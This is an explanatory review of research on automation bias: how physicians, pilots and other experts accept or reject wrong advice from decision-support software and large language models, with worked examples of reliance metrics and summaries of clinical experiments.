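# How reliably do domain experts catch wrong advice from AI assistants?

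## What counts as catching wrong advice, and how is it measured?

Decision support is software that gives a professional a recommendation, classification or warning about a case and leaves the decision to the professional. Medicine and aviation have used it for decades. It relies on human oversight, which means that a qualified person monitors the system's outputs and can reject or correct them. Many plans for using artificial intelligence (AI) safely also depend on human oversight. Researchers have studied how well it works with physicians more often than with any other profession.

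Doctors may use several generations of this software in one week to care for a patient with palpitations. An electrocardiogram (ECG) machine records the heart's electrical activity and prints an interpretation at the top of the page, such as "atrial fibrillation", a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. If the doctor agrees and prescribes a blood thinner, the prescribing software compares it with the patient's other drugs and shows a warning when a fixed rule matches a dangerous pair. An image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, may mark suspicious areas on a chest scan. The doctor may also type the whole history into a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT or Claude, an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, and ask what else could explain the symptoms.

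Any of these can be wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that the computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a laboratory analyser gives the doctor a number to interpret, whereas decision support supplies the interpretation. The software's accuracy therefore does not determine how accurate the doctor will be when using it. The errors that the doctor catches are also hard to count, because a final answer alone seldom shows whether the doctor checked the advice.

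### The origin in aviation

The vocabulary comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what people do when a flight computer errs and named the main problem automation bias. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines the term as errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. This produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor treats a patient for atrial fibrillation because a printout wrongly reports it. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous pair of drugs because no warning appeared.

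*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate. Six times the aid failed to announce an event, and six times it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map.

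Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions; 23% followed all six, and one person followed none. The unaided group provides a proper baseline for the omission result, since both groups had the same gauges, but not for the commission result, since it received no false instructions.

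Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports on simulated flights in which virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, and in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. This difference between what people say and what they do is one reason researchers prefer to observe what people do with advice rather than ask how much they trust it.

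The terms "omission error" and "commission error" describe outcomes, not causes. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the common word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause, and therefore the wrong remedy, because several mechanisms produce omission errors. Some commission errors come from a failure to look, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would show the advice is wrong and follow the advice anyway.

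### Four outcomes, and two ways to fail

Advice can be right or wrong, and the professional can follow or reject it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Professional follows the advice | Professional rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Help accepted | Help refused |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error | Wrong advice caught |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An override is any decision that departs from the advice, so it covers the whole right-hand column of the table. If a hospital reports that its doctors override 30% of warnings, that figure doesn't show how vigilant they are, because the warnings they overrode may have been right or wrong. Omission errors fit the table only if silence counts as advice that nothing needs attention.

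A detection rate means little without knowing what experts did with the right advice, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every piece of wrong advice and gain nothing from the software. NHS Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, guidance for British health workers, describes two ways of refusing good help: "aversion bias", which is scepticism towards AI despite strong evidence for it, and "alert fatigue", in which clinicians ignore alerts after too many incorrect ones. Help can also go unused. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which the LLM GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%.

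Catching wrong advice requires not only rejecting it but also reaching the correct answer. A physician may reject the computer's wrong diagnosis and settle on a different wrong one. This can't happen in studies with only two possible answers, but diagnosis usually involves more than two, and what matters to the patient is whether the final answer is correct.

### How average accuracy hides failed checking

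The simplest way to evaluate decision support is to ask whether people make better decisions with it than without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some research does this by comparing the accuracy of a person and AI together with that of the person alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. However, this accuracy can rise even when people check the AI's advice much less.

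Suppose a physician working alone is right in 70% of 200 cases, and is equally accurate on all kinds of case. An AI is right in 160 of the cases and wrong in 40. With the AI's advice, the physician is right in 144 of the 160 cases the AI got right, but in only 16 of the 40 it got wrong.

| Cases | Physician alone | Physician with advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (160) | 112 right (70%) | 144 right (90%) |
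| AI wrong (40) | 28 right (70%) | 16 right (40%) |
| All (200) | 140 right (70%) | 160 right (80%) |

Overall accuracy rose by ten points, so the software would look like a success in a trial that reported only the bottom row. But the row above it shows that when the AI was wrong, correct answers fell from 28 to 16. The 32 correct answers gained where the AI was right outweigh the 12 lost where it was wrong only because right advice was four times as common.

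The physician with advice also gets 160 answers right, the same 80% that the AI scores alone. The physician corrected 16 of the AI's wrong answers but replaced 16 of its right answers with wrong ones.

Overall accuracy also rises when the AI improves and the physician does not. If the AI erred in only 10 of the 200 cases, and the physician still got 90% right under good advice and 40% under bad, overall accuracy would rise to 87.5% even though the physician was no better at catching errors. Accuracy on the cases with wrong advice is therefore the relevant measure of how much protection a human gives.

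Skitka's flight simulator study found this pattern in real people. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid therefore helped overall, even though its users missed about two in five of the events it failed to announce.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates how often people agree with advice from how well they judge it. The experiment sorted every trial into the four outcomes and compared interfaces that gave people progressively richer advice. With richer interfaces, people followed correct advice more often but overrode wrong advice less often, losing 0.88 percentage points on the second measure for each point gained on the first. If they had simply agreed more with all advice, right or wrong, the loss would have been exactly one point. The richer interfaces therefore made people agree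 more often but barely changed how well they told good advice from bad.

### Judgements before and after, or separate groups

To learn whether advice changed a professional's mind, researchers need to know the professional's initial judgement. In a before-and-after design, the professional records this judgement before seeing the advice and may revise it afterwards. Researchers can then count negative consultations, in which a professional switches from a correct judgement to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice.

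The four outcomes can be divided further by whether the person's first judgement matched the advice. When it did, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, the final answer can't be used to measure reliance, because the person would have given it anyway. Researchers classify such cases differently. For example, a physician might wrongly suspect pneumonia, read that the AI suspects it too, and keep that diagnosis. Raees and Papangelis describe three definitions in current use. The oldest counts this as over-reliance, since the final answer follows wrong advice. The second excludes the case. The third calls it "detrimental reliance", because the software confirmed a mistake it might have corrected. Two studies that observe the same behaviour can therefore report different rates.

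The definition that leaves such cases out gives a measure called relative self-reliance. It is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. Suppose the 200 cases above came from a before-and-after study, and the drop from 28 correct answers to 16 consisted entirely of reversals. The physician kept 16 of 28 right answers, a relative self-reliance of 57%. The 12 reversals are 43% of the cases in which the physician was right at first and the advice was wrong, 30% of all cases with wrong advice, and 6% of all cases. Each figure is accurate, but a reader who sees only the last may well conclude that the problem is small.

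Asking professionals for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice has two weaknesses. People change their minds on a second look even without advice, so some reversals would have happened anyway. Giving a first judgement also makes professionals think the case through, which a busy doctor who sees the AI's answer at once may never do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts the first judgement as an advantage, because it keeps participants from anchoring on the recommendation alone and allows a comparison with the best result possible from combining their predictions with the AI's. That is right for theoretical work, but the results may overstate how well doctors catch wrong advice on a ward where the advice appears first.

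The alternative is to compare separate groups, one judging the cases without advice and the other judging the same cases with it. If people are assigned at random, the difference between the groups is the average effect of the advice, including any effect on people who never formed a view of their own. This design cannot show whose mind changed. In the 200-case example, there would be 28 correct answers without advice and 16 with it, but the difference could mean that 12 right judgements turned wrong, or that 15 did and three wrong ones were corrected.

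Researchers can still estimate acceptance from group data. For each case, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the share of the unadvised group that disagreed with the AI and calculates the proportion by which advice reduced it. If 70% of unadvised physicians disagree with a wrong recommendation and 40% of advised physicians do, the reduction is 30 points out of 70, an acceptance rate of 43%. Simple agreement with the wrong advice in the advised group is 60%, but that includes the 30% who would have given the same wrong answer without it.

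Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used the before-and-after design and four gave advice from the start; some used both. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers. The measures are well developed, but mostly from experiments on people who had no professional knowledge to help them catch an error.

### When the answer is a number

Some professional judgements are estimates, and there a person can accept advice in part. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

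weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist looks at an image of tissue and estimates that 40% of its cells are tumour cells. The software's estimate is 70%, and the pathologist revises theirs to 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it fully. A negative weight means that the person moved away from the advice, perhaps out of distrust.

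*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists on this task, traces the measure to Harvey and Fischer (1997) and lists its faults. The formula divides by zero if the first estimate equals the advice. Many researchers also clip values below 0 or above 1, which can hide how strongly the advice influenced people. For comparison, the paper cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners (GPs) judging cancer risk with AI in which the mean weight was about 0.54.

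Whether any of these weights improves an estimate depends on the true answer. If the true share of tumour cells is 70%, our pathologist's weight of 0.5 has halved an error of 30 points. If it is 40%, the same weight has moved a correct estimate 15 points off. Averaging the two estimates is reasonable when the sources are independent and about equally accurate, but it means that someone who was right adopts half of any error in the advice. To measure detection, a study has to report the weight separately for good and bad advice.

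### Accepting wrong advice and being harmed by it

The difference between agreeing with wrong advice and being misled by it matters most when reading the early medical reviews, whose figures are still cited. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), contains a systematic review that Goddard and colleagues also published as a journal article. The review reports both kinds of result, which need to be kept separate.

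One measure is the rate of negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after using the system. In four studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The denominator is all cases, including those with good advice and those in which the clinician was wrong from the start. The 6% comes from a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, in which physicians also gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases, for a net gain of six points. The 11% comes from physicians who looked up answers in electronic resources they chose themselves, rather than using software that recommends a diagnosis.

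Goddard's own experiment shows how such a rate can understate the effect of wrong advice. Twenty-six British GPs wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated cases each, first alone and then with advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, and GPs switched from right to wrong in 5.2% of the 520 cases, or about 27. But only about 156 cases came with wrong advice. If the GPs were right at first in about half of those, as they were overall, there were fewer than 80 cases in which wrong advice could have led them to change a correct prescription. By this rough estimate, they switched to a wrong one in about a third of those cases.

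The other kind of result comes from comparing separate groups. Goddard pooled four studies and found that clinicians who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make the wrong decision than clinicians who did not (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Three studies concerned computer readings of ECGs. In the fourth, which doesn't fit well with the others, nurses looked for medication errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders. Across all four, clinicians erred in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the wrong advice and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it.

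More than half of the decisions under wrong advice were wrong, but most of those errors would probably have happened anyway. About 12 percentage points of the error rate can be attributed to the advice. Agreement with wrong advice also counts people who already held the same wrong view, so Goddard regards negative consultations as the clearest measure of automation bias. However, the four studies behind the 6% to 11% range did not control for people who would have changed their minds regardless.

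Later papers often cite the 26% figure incorrectly. Rosbach and colleagues, for instance, credit it to Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), but Goddard calculated it. Lyell and Coiera instead examined the kinds of task in which automation bias occurs. They included 40 of 890 papers, only six of them from health care. Human factors specialists had mostly attributed the bias to doing several tasks at once, as pilots do, but Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where the advice was hard to verify. They also found that few of the studies had tested the bias for statistical significance against a control condition, so much of the literature up to 2015 could show that people followed wrong advice but not that the advice had caused the error.

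## How often do physicians accept wrong advice in experiments?

Experimenters can test whether wrong advice causes errors by inserting mistakes into the advice and randomly assigning who receives them. A team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences and several Pakistani hospitals and medical schools did this with ChatGPT in the summer of 2025.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

The trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. For each case, they could choose whether to consult a recommendation from OpenAI's LLM ChatGPT-4o, and they could also use their usual reference sources.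 Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of their six recommendations.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

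These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was twice the average, or about 29 points for the top diagnosis before adjustment. NEJM Clinician, a digest for practising doctors, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger still.

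The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether wrong advice led these physicians to abandon right answers. A physician who would miss a diagnosis alone might make it when ChatGPT names it and miss it when ChatGPT names something else. That physician does worse with flawed advice because they lack correct help, not because they abandoned a right answer. Another physician might have made the diagnosis alone and then dropped it for ChatGPT's wrong one. Both would contribute in the same way to the gap between physicians given good advice and those given flawed advice.

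How much of the gap is due to losing correct help depends on how much that help improves scores, and the evidence on this conflicts. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team, compared physicians who had an LLM and conventional resources with physicians who had only conventional resources. LUMS reports that, among 58 physicians who had all had 20 hours of training, those with GPT-4o scored 71% and those without it scored 43%. Correct help, mixed with any errors the model made by itself, therefore raised scores by 28 points. In the later trial, the gap in reasoning scores on the three tampered cases, doubled as above, was also between 23 and 28 points, so lost help could explain all of it.

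But *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, found that access to the model raised scores by only two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). If the model helped the physicians in Pakistan that little, nearly all of their loss was harm from the wrong advice. The Pakistan team's earlier trial seems the better guide, since it drew on similar physicians with the same training and the same model. Still, its cases may have differed in difficulty from those in the later trial, so subtracting one result from the other would be rash. A third group without ChatGPT in the later trial would have shown how much of the loss was harm.

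The same ambiguity affects a smaller study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-eight physicians diagnosed five cases each, first alone, then with an LLM's ten most likely diagnoses, and then with its reasoning as well. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the physicians' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. However, the analysis groups unchanged answers with worse ones, and a physician whose answer stayed the same has not necessarily accepted wrong advice.

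### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They pointed out that wrong information from a colleague also misleads physicians, so the result may have little to do with AI in particular. They also argued that uniform scepticism towards AI is the wrong remedy.

An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but to compare AI with colleagues, the experiment told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Six of the eight diagnoses were accurate, and the two inaccurate ones were assigned to cases at random.

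Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or from a radiologist made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. On the two cases with inaccurate advice, 28% of the radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

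Gaube and colleagues call the people who failed both times "susceptible", which is a little too strong. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, and some of these physicians would have missed the diagnosis anyway. The difference in accuracy between good and bad advice again combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. The comparison between source labels avoids this problem because the advice was the same under both. It supports the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that physicians follow bad advice because it is advice, whoever it seems to come from.

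The experiment by Gaube and colleagues tested only the effect of labeling advice as coming from a colleague or a program. They note that physicians usually ask a colleague after their own first look at a case and can then talk it over, whereas software may present its diagnosis before the physician has formed a view and give no sign of doubt. The experiment removed these differences by presenting both kinds of advice in the same written form and at the same point in each case.

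### Dermatologists who ignored most of the advice

A large experiment shows that scepticism can do harm. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, sent 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw an AI's rating, and could then change their own. They knew that the AI was right in about 80% of cases. The researchers had set it to be wrong on five of the 24 images.

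The AI's advice seldom changed whether these dermatologists were right. When they were right at first and then saw wrong advice, their final answer was wrong in 82 of 569 cases (14%). When they were wrong at first and then saw correct advice, they corrected the error in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. They would have scored 79% if they had copied the AI every time.

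Part of this stubbornness comes from how the researchers scored the slider. An answer counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 50 after correct advice that a lesion was malignant was still counted as wrong. But the weight of advice, which does include such partial moves, was also only about 10% on average, well below the 30% that Rosbach and colleagues cite as typical.

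A newer study of the same specialty had quite different results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered, then saw an LLM's answer and the guideline and textbook passages it cited as support. They judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer, then kept or changed their own.

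When the physicians were right and the LLM was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When they were wrong and the LLM was right, they switched to the correct answer in 64% of cases. They accepted wrong advice more than twice as often as Küper's dermatologists, and correct advice more than six times as often. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Judged by final answers alone, these more trusting physicians benefited much more from AI than the dermatologists did, as opponents of uniform scepticism would expect. But the gain depended on the accuracy of the LLM, which was right on about 87% of the questions. With a sufficiently worse one, the same habits would have lowered the physicians' accuracy.

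The cited passages seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians who thought that at least one passage supported the LLM's wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the quality of the citations, so questions with convincing passages may have been harder. Even so, these physicians were misled by evidence they had read, rather than deferring blindly to the LLM.

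### Low trust that did not lead to rejection

Physicians who sense something wrong with a recommendation may still follow it. The radiologists in Gaube's study rated advice as worse when it seemed to come from an AI, but the label did not change how well they diagnosed.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study that measured both trust and behaviour. Most of the 68 participants were nurses, and only nine were physicians. Each participant read 21 short vignettes with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on seven-point scales for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it.

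The participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones after adjustment, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They accepted more than four-fifths of the correct recommendations, and rejected or left unanswered the other 112 of 680. This difference suggests that they were not guessing and could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but their threshold for rejecting advice was too high.

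More surprisingly, participants didn't learn to be stricter. After each vignette, the researchers told them whether the AI had been right, and awarded or deducted points for their decision. In both versions of the test, the first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the fifth. The acceptance rate for the ten remaining wrong recommendations was 51%, even though every participant had by then seen the AI fail. The later vignettes may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that feedback was useless, but there is no sign that it helped.

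The result may not apply well to physicians. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody verified the professions they reported. Most were nurses, who are not usually asked to make this kind of diagnostic judgement alone, and they never gave a diagnosis of their own. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Küper's because of the participants and the task. Küper's participants were specialists classifying images in their own field, while theirs were mainly nurses assessing general cases.

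A simulation in breast imaging found a similar mismatch between trust and behaviour among doctors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with the experts' view and one with an estimate that was off by at least 33 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them. The residents' median confidence in the estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was sound and 2 when it was wrong, which means many of them noticed a problem.

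Each resident classified the finding on BI-RADS, the standard scale from clearly normal to highly suspicious, and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. With wrong estimates, correct classifications fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Correct recommendations fell further, from 84.0% to 67.3%. The decline occurred almost entirely among residents early in their training.

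Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as evidence that trainees can classify a lesion correctly and still let the AI sway their next decision. A resident might rate a lump as suspicious, see the AI's estimate of a 20% cancer risk, and order a follow-up scan when a biopsy was needed. A hospital that checked only the classification would miss this error. But the researchers inferred this pattern from separate group averages for the two answers. They did not report how often a resident classified a case correctly but then made the wrong decision. Some of their figures show the opposite pattern. On malignant cases with a misleading estimate, residents early in their training classified only 16% correctly but chose the right next step in 48%, so in at least 32% of those cases they made the right decision after a wrong classification.

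### When outcomes contradict the AI

In all these experiments, participants could detect the error only through medical knowledge or by reading the case closely. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI's error if it showed in their own patients' results.

Physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's actual effect. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug's true effectiveness, defined as the difference between the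 two rates, was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Only the label distinguished the patients, so it must have caused both differences. The label was also harmful, at least nominally, because untreated patients had a 20% chance of recovery, compared with 70% for treated patients.

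The physicians' own choices made the error difficult to see. A typical physician treated nine in ten of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. The "less sensitive" patients got the drug less often, so fewer of them recovered. Given the treatment rates, one would expect about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients to recover and 48% of the "less sensitive" ones. The AI would have seemed right to a physician who compared the two groups without accounting for who had received the drug.

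That explanation can't account for the results of the second experiment, which tested 118 other physicians. This time the drug had no effect, so 70% of patients in both groups recovered whether or not they were treated. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

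The AI's classification accounts for only part of the physicians' error. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Perhaps the physicians reported how often treated patients got better and forgot to subtract the recoveries that would have happened anyway, a mistake people also make without AI. But the AI's classification, not this mistake, explains why they rated the same drug about 20 points lower for patients with the other label, who recovered just as often when treated.

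Vinas and colleagues concede that it may have been reasonable to trust the labels. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, had no patient histories, and had no reason to suspect that the AI was untested. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to, and with good reason, since a single doctor sees far fewer patients than the people who develop a classification. This defence covers the physicians' initial decision to give the drug more readily to one group, but it is weaker for their final ratings of how well the drug had worked, which came after 60 outcomes. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in ordinary internet users, and medical training did not remove it here.

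### The experiments compared

The table sets the main results side by side. The last column needs care, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Participants | Task | Share of wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists, 127 other physicians | Diagnosing chest X-rays | 2 of 8 | 28% of radiologists and 42% of the others wrong on both cases with wrong advice |
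| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Judging images of skin lesions | 5 of 24 | 14% of correct first judgements lost after wrong advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians in dermatology | Multiple-choice questions | About 13% | 35% of correct first answers lost after wrong advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians with AI training | Diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 in one group, none in the other | Top diagnosis 76.1% with flawed advice, 90.5% with error-free advice |
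| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | Accepting or rejecting recommendations | 11 of 21 | 50% of wrong recommendations accepted |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents | Assessing written breast-imaging reports | Half | Correct next step 67.3% with wrong estimates, 84.0% with sound ones |
| Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 physicians | Treating fictitious patients | All labels meaningless | Treated 89% against 56%, and 78% against 37%, according to the label |

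Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. Küper's 14% refers only to cases in which the dermatologist was right at first. Across all 1,115 cases with wrong advice, the dermatologists were wrong in 49% before they saw the advice and 56% afterwards, so the advice added about seven points. The 56% on its own would look worse than the result of the pilot study with nurses. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask for a first judgement, so nobody can say how many of their participants would have made the same mistake alone.

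Only a few experiments can be compared on how often participants who were initially right switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Dermatologists did so in 14% of such cases in Küper's experiment and 35% in Chanda's. For GPs in Goddard's prescribing experiment, a rough estimate is one third. In all three experiments, participants answered both before and after seeing the advice, which may have made them more resistant to wrong advice.

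That design also counts reversals that wrong advice did not cause. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing an AI's diagnosis, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis.

The participants also differed in how well they could check the advice. Dermatologists can check an AI's opinion of a skin lesion against years of practice, while the physicians in the fictitious drug trials had only the outcomes. GPs assessing skin lesions are somewhere in between. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot survey of 50 GPs, only 10% correctly disagreed when a fictitious AI tool gave the wrong diagnosis, which is nearly the opposite of Küper's result on a similar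 task.

Acceptance also depends on the kind of error, so an experimenter can get a high or a low rate from the same physicians by choosing different mistakes. Küper and colleagues chose at random which images would get wrong advice, so some of the mistakes may have been obvious to a specialist. The physicians in Chanda's experiment saw errors that an LLM had made on its own, often on questions where the cited text seemed to support the wrong answer. In Gaube's experiment, bad advice was especially damaging on two X-rays that showed disease in places doctors often overlook.

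The share of wrong advice, by contrast, explains little by itself about how often people accept it. The participants who saw the highest share of wrong recommendations got wrong advice half the time and still accepted half of it. The order in which errors appear may matter more. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, the first ten suggestions were always correct, and when wrong ones followed, radiologists' accuracy on those images fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience.

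## Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions hurt every group of radiologists, but the most experienced did least badly. Experienced radiologists may be better at rejecting wrong advice, or they may just be better at reading mammograms, so that more of them had the right answer to begin with. In the second case, wrong advice from an AI could lead experienced radiologists to abandon as large a share of their right answers as novices do.

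### An experiment with mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers controlled the suggestions, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct category with right advice | Correct category with wrong advice |
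|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch expected wrong AI suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice.

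When the AI's advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. If the AI were right 95% of the time, these figures would give the inexperienced radiologists an overall accuracy of 77% and the very experienced ones 80%. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice the benefit of experience.

According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. As in Gaube's experiment, the fall from 82% to 46% therefore combines the loss of help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. Without that comparison, it is also hard to tell whether experience protected against wrong advice. Suppose that, working alone, the very experienced radiologists would have classified 70% of the 12 mammograms correctly and the inexperienced ones 30%. Each group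 would then have lost about a third of its right answers to wrong advice, and experience would have given no extra protection. If both groups would have scored 70% alone, the inexperienced would have lost almost three-quarters of their right answers and the very experienced about a third.

When the AI suggested a category that was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the others did, a result that comes closer to measuring resistance. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. But inexperienced radiologists may also rate mammograms too high when they work alone, and the very experienced group had only five members. A BI-RADS category is also not a diagnosis, so a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

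### False alarms on brain scans

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed into the brain. Each read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI detection program and once without it. On half of the scans, the program had wrongly flagged a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

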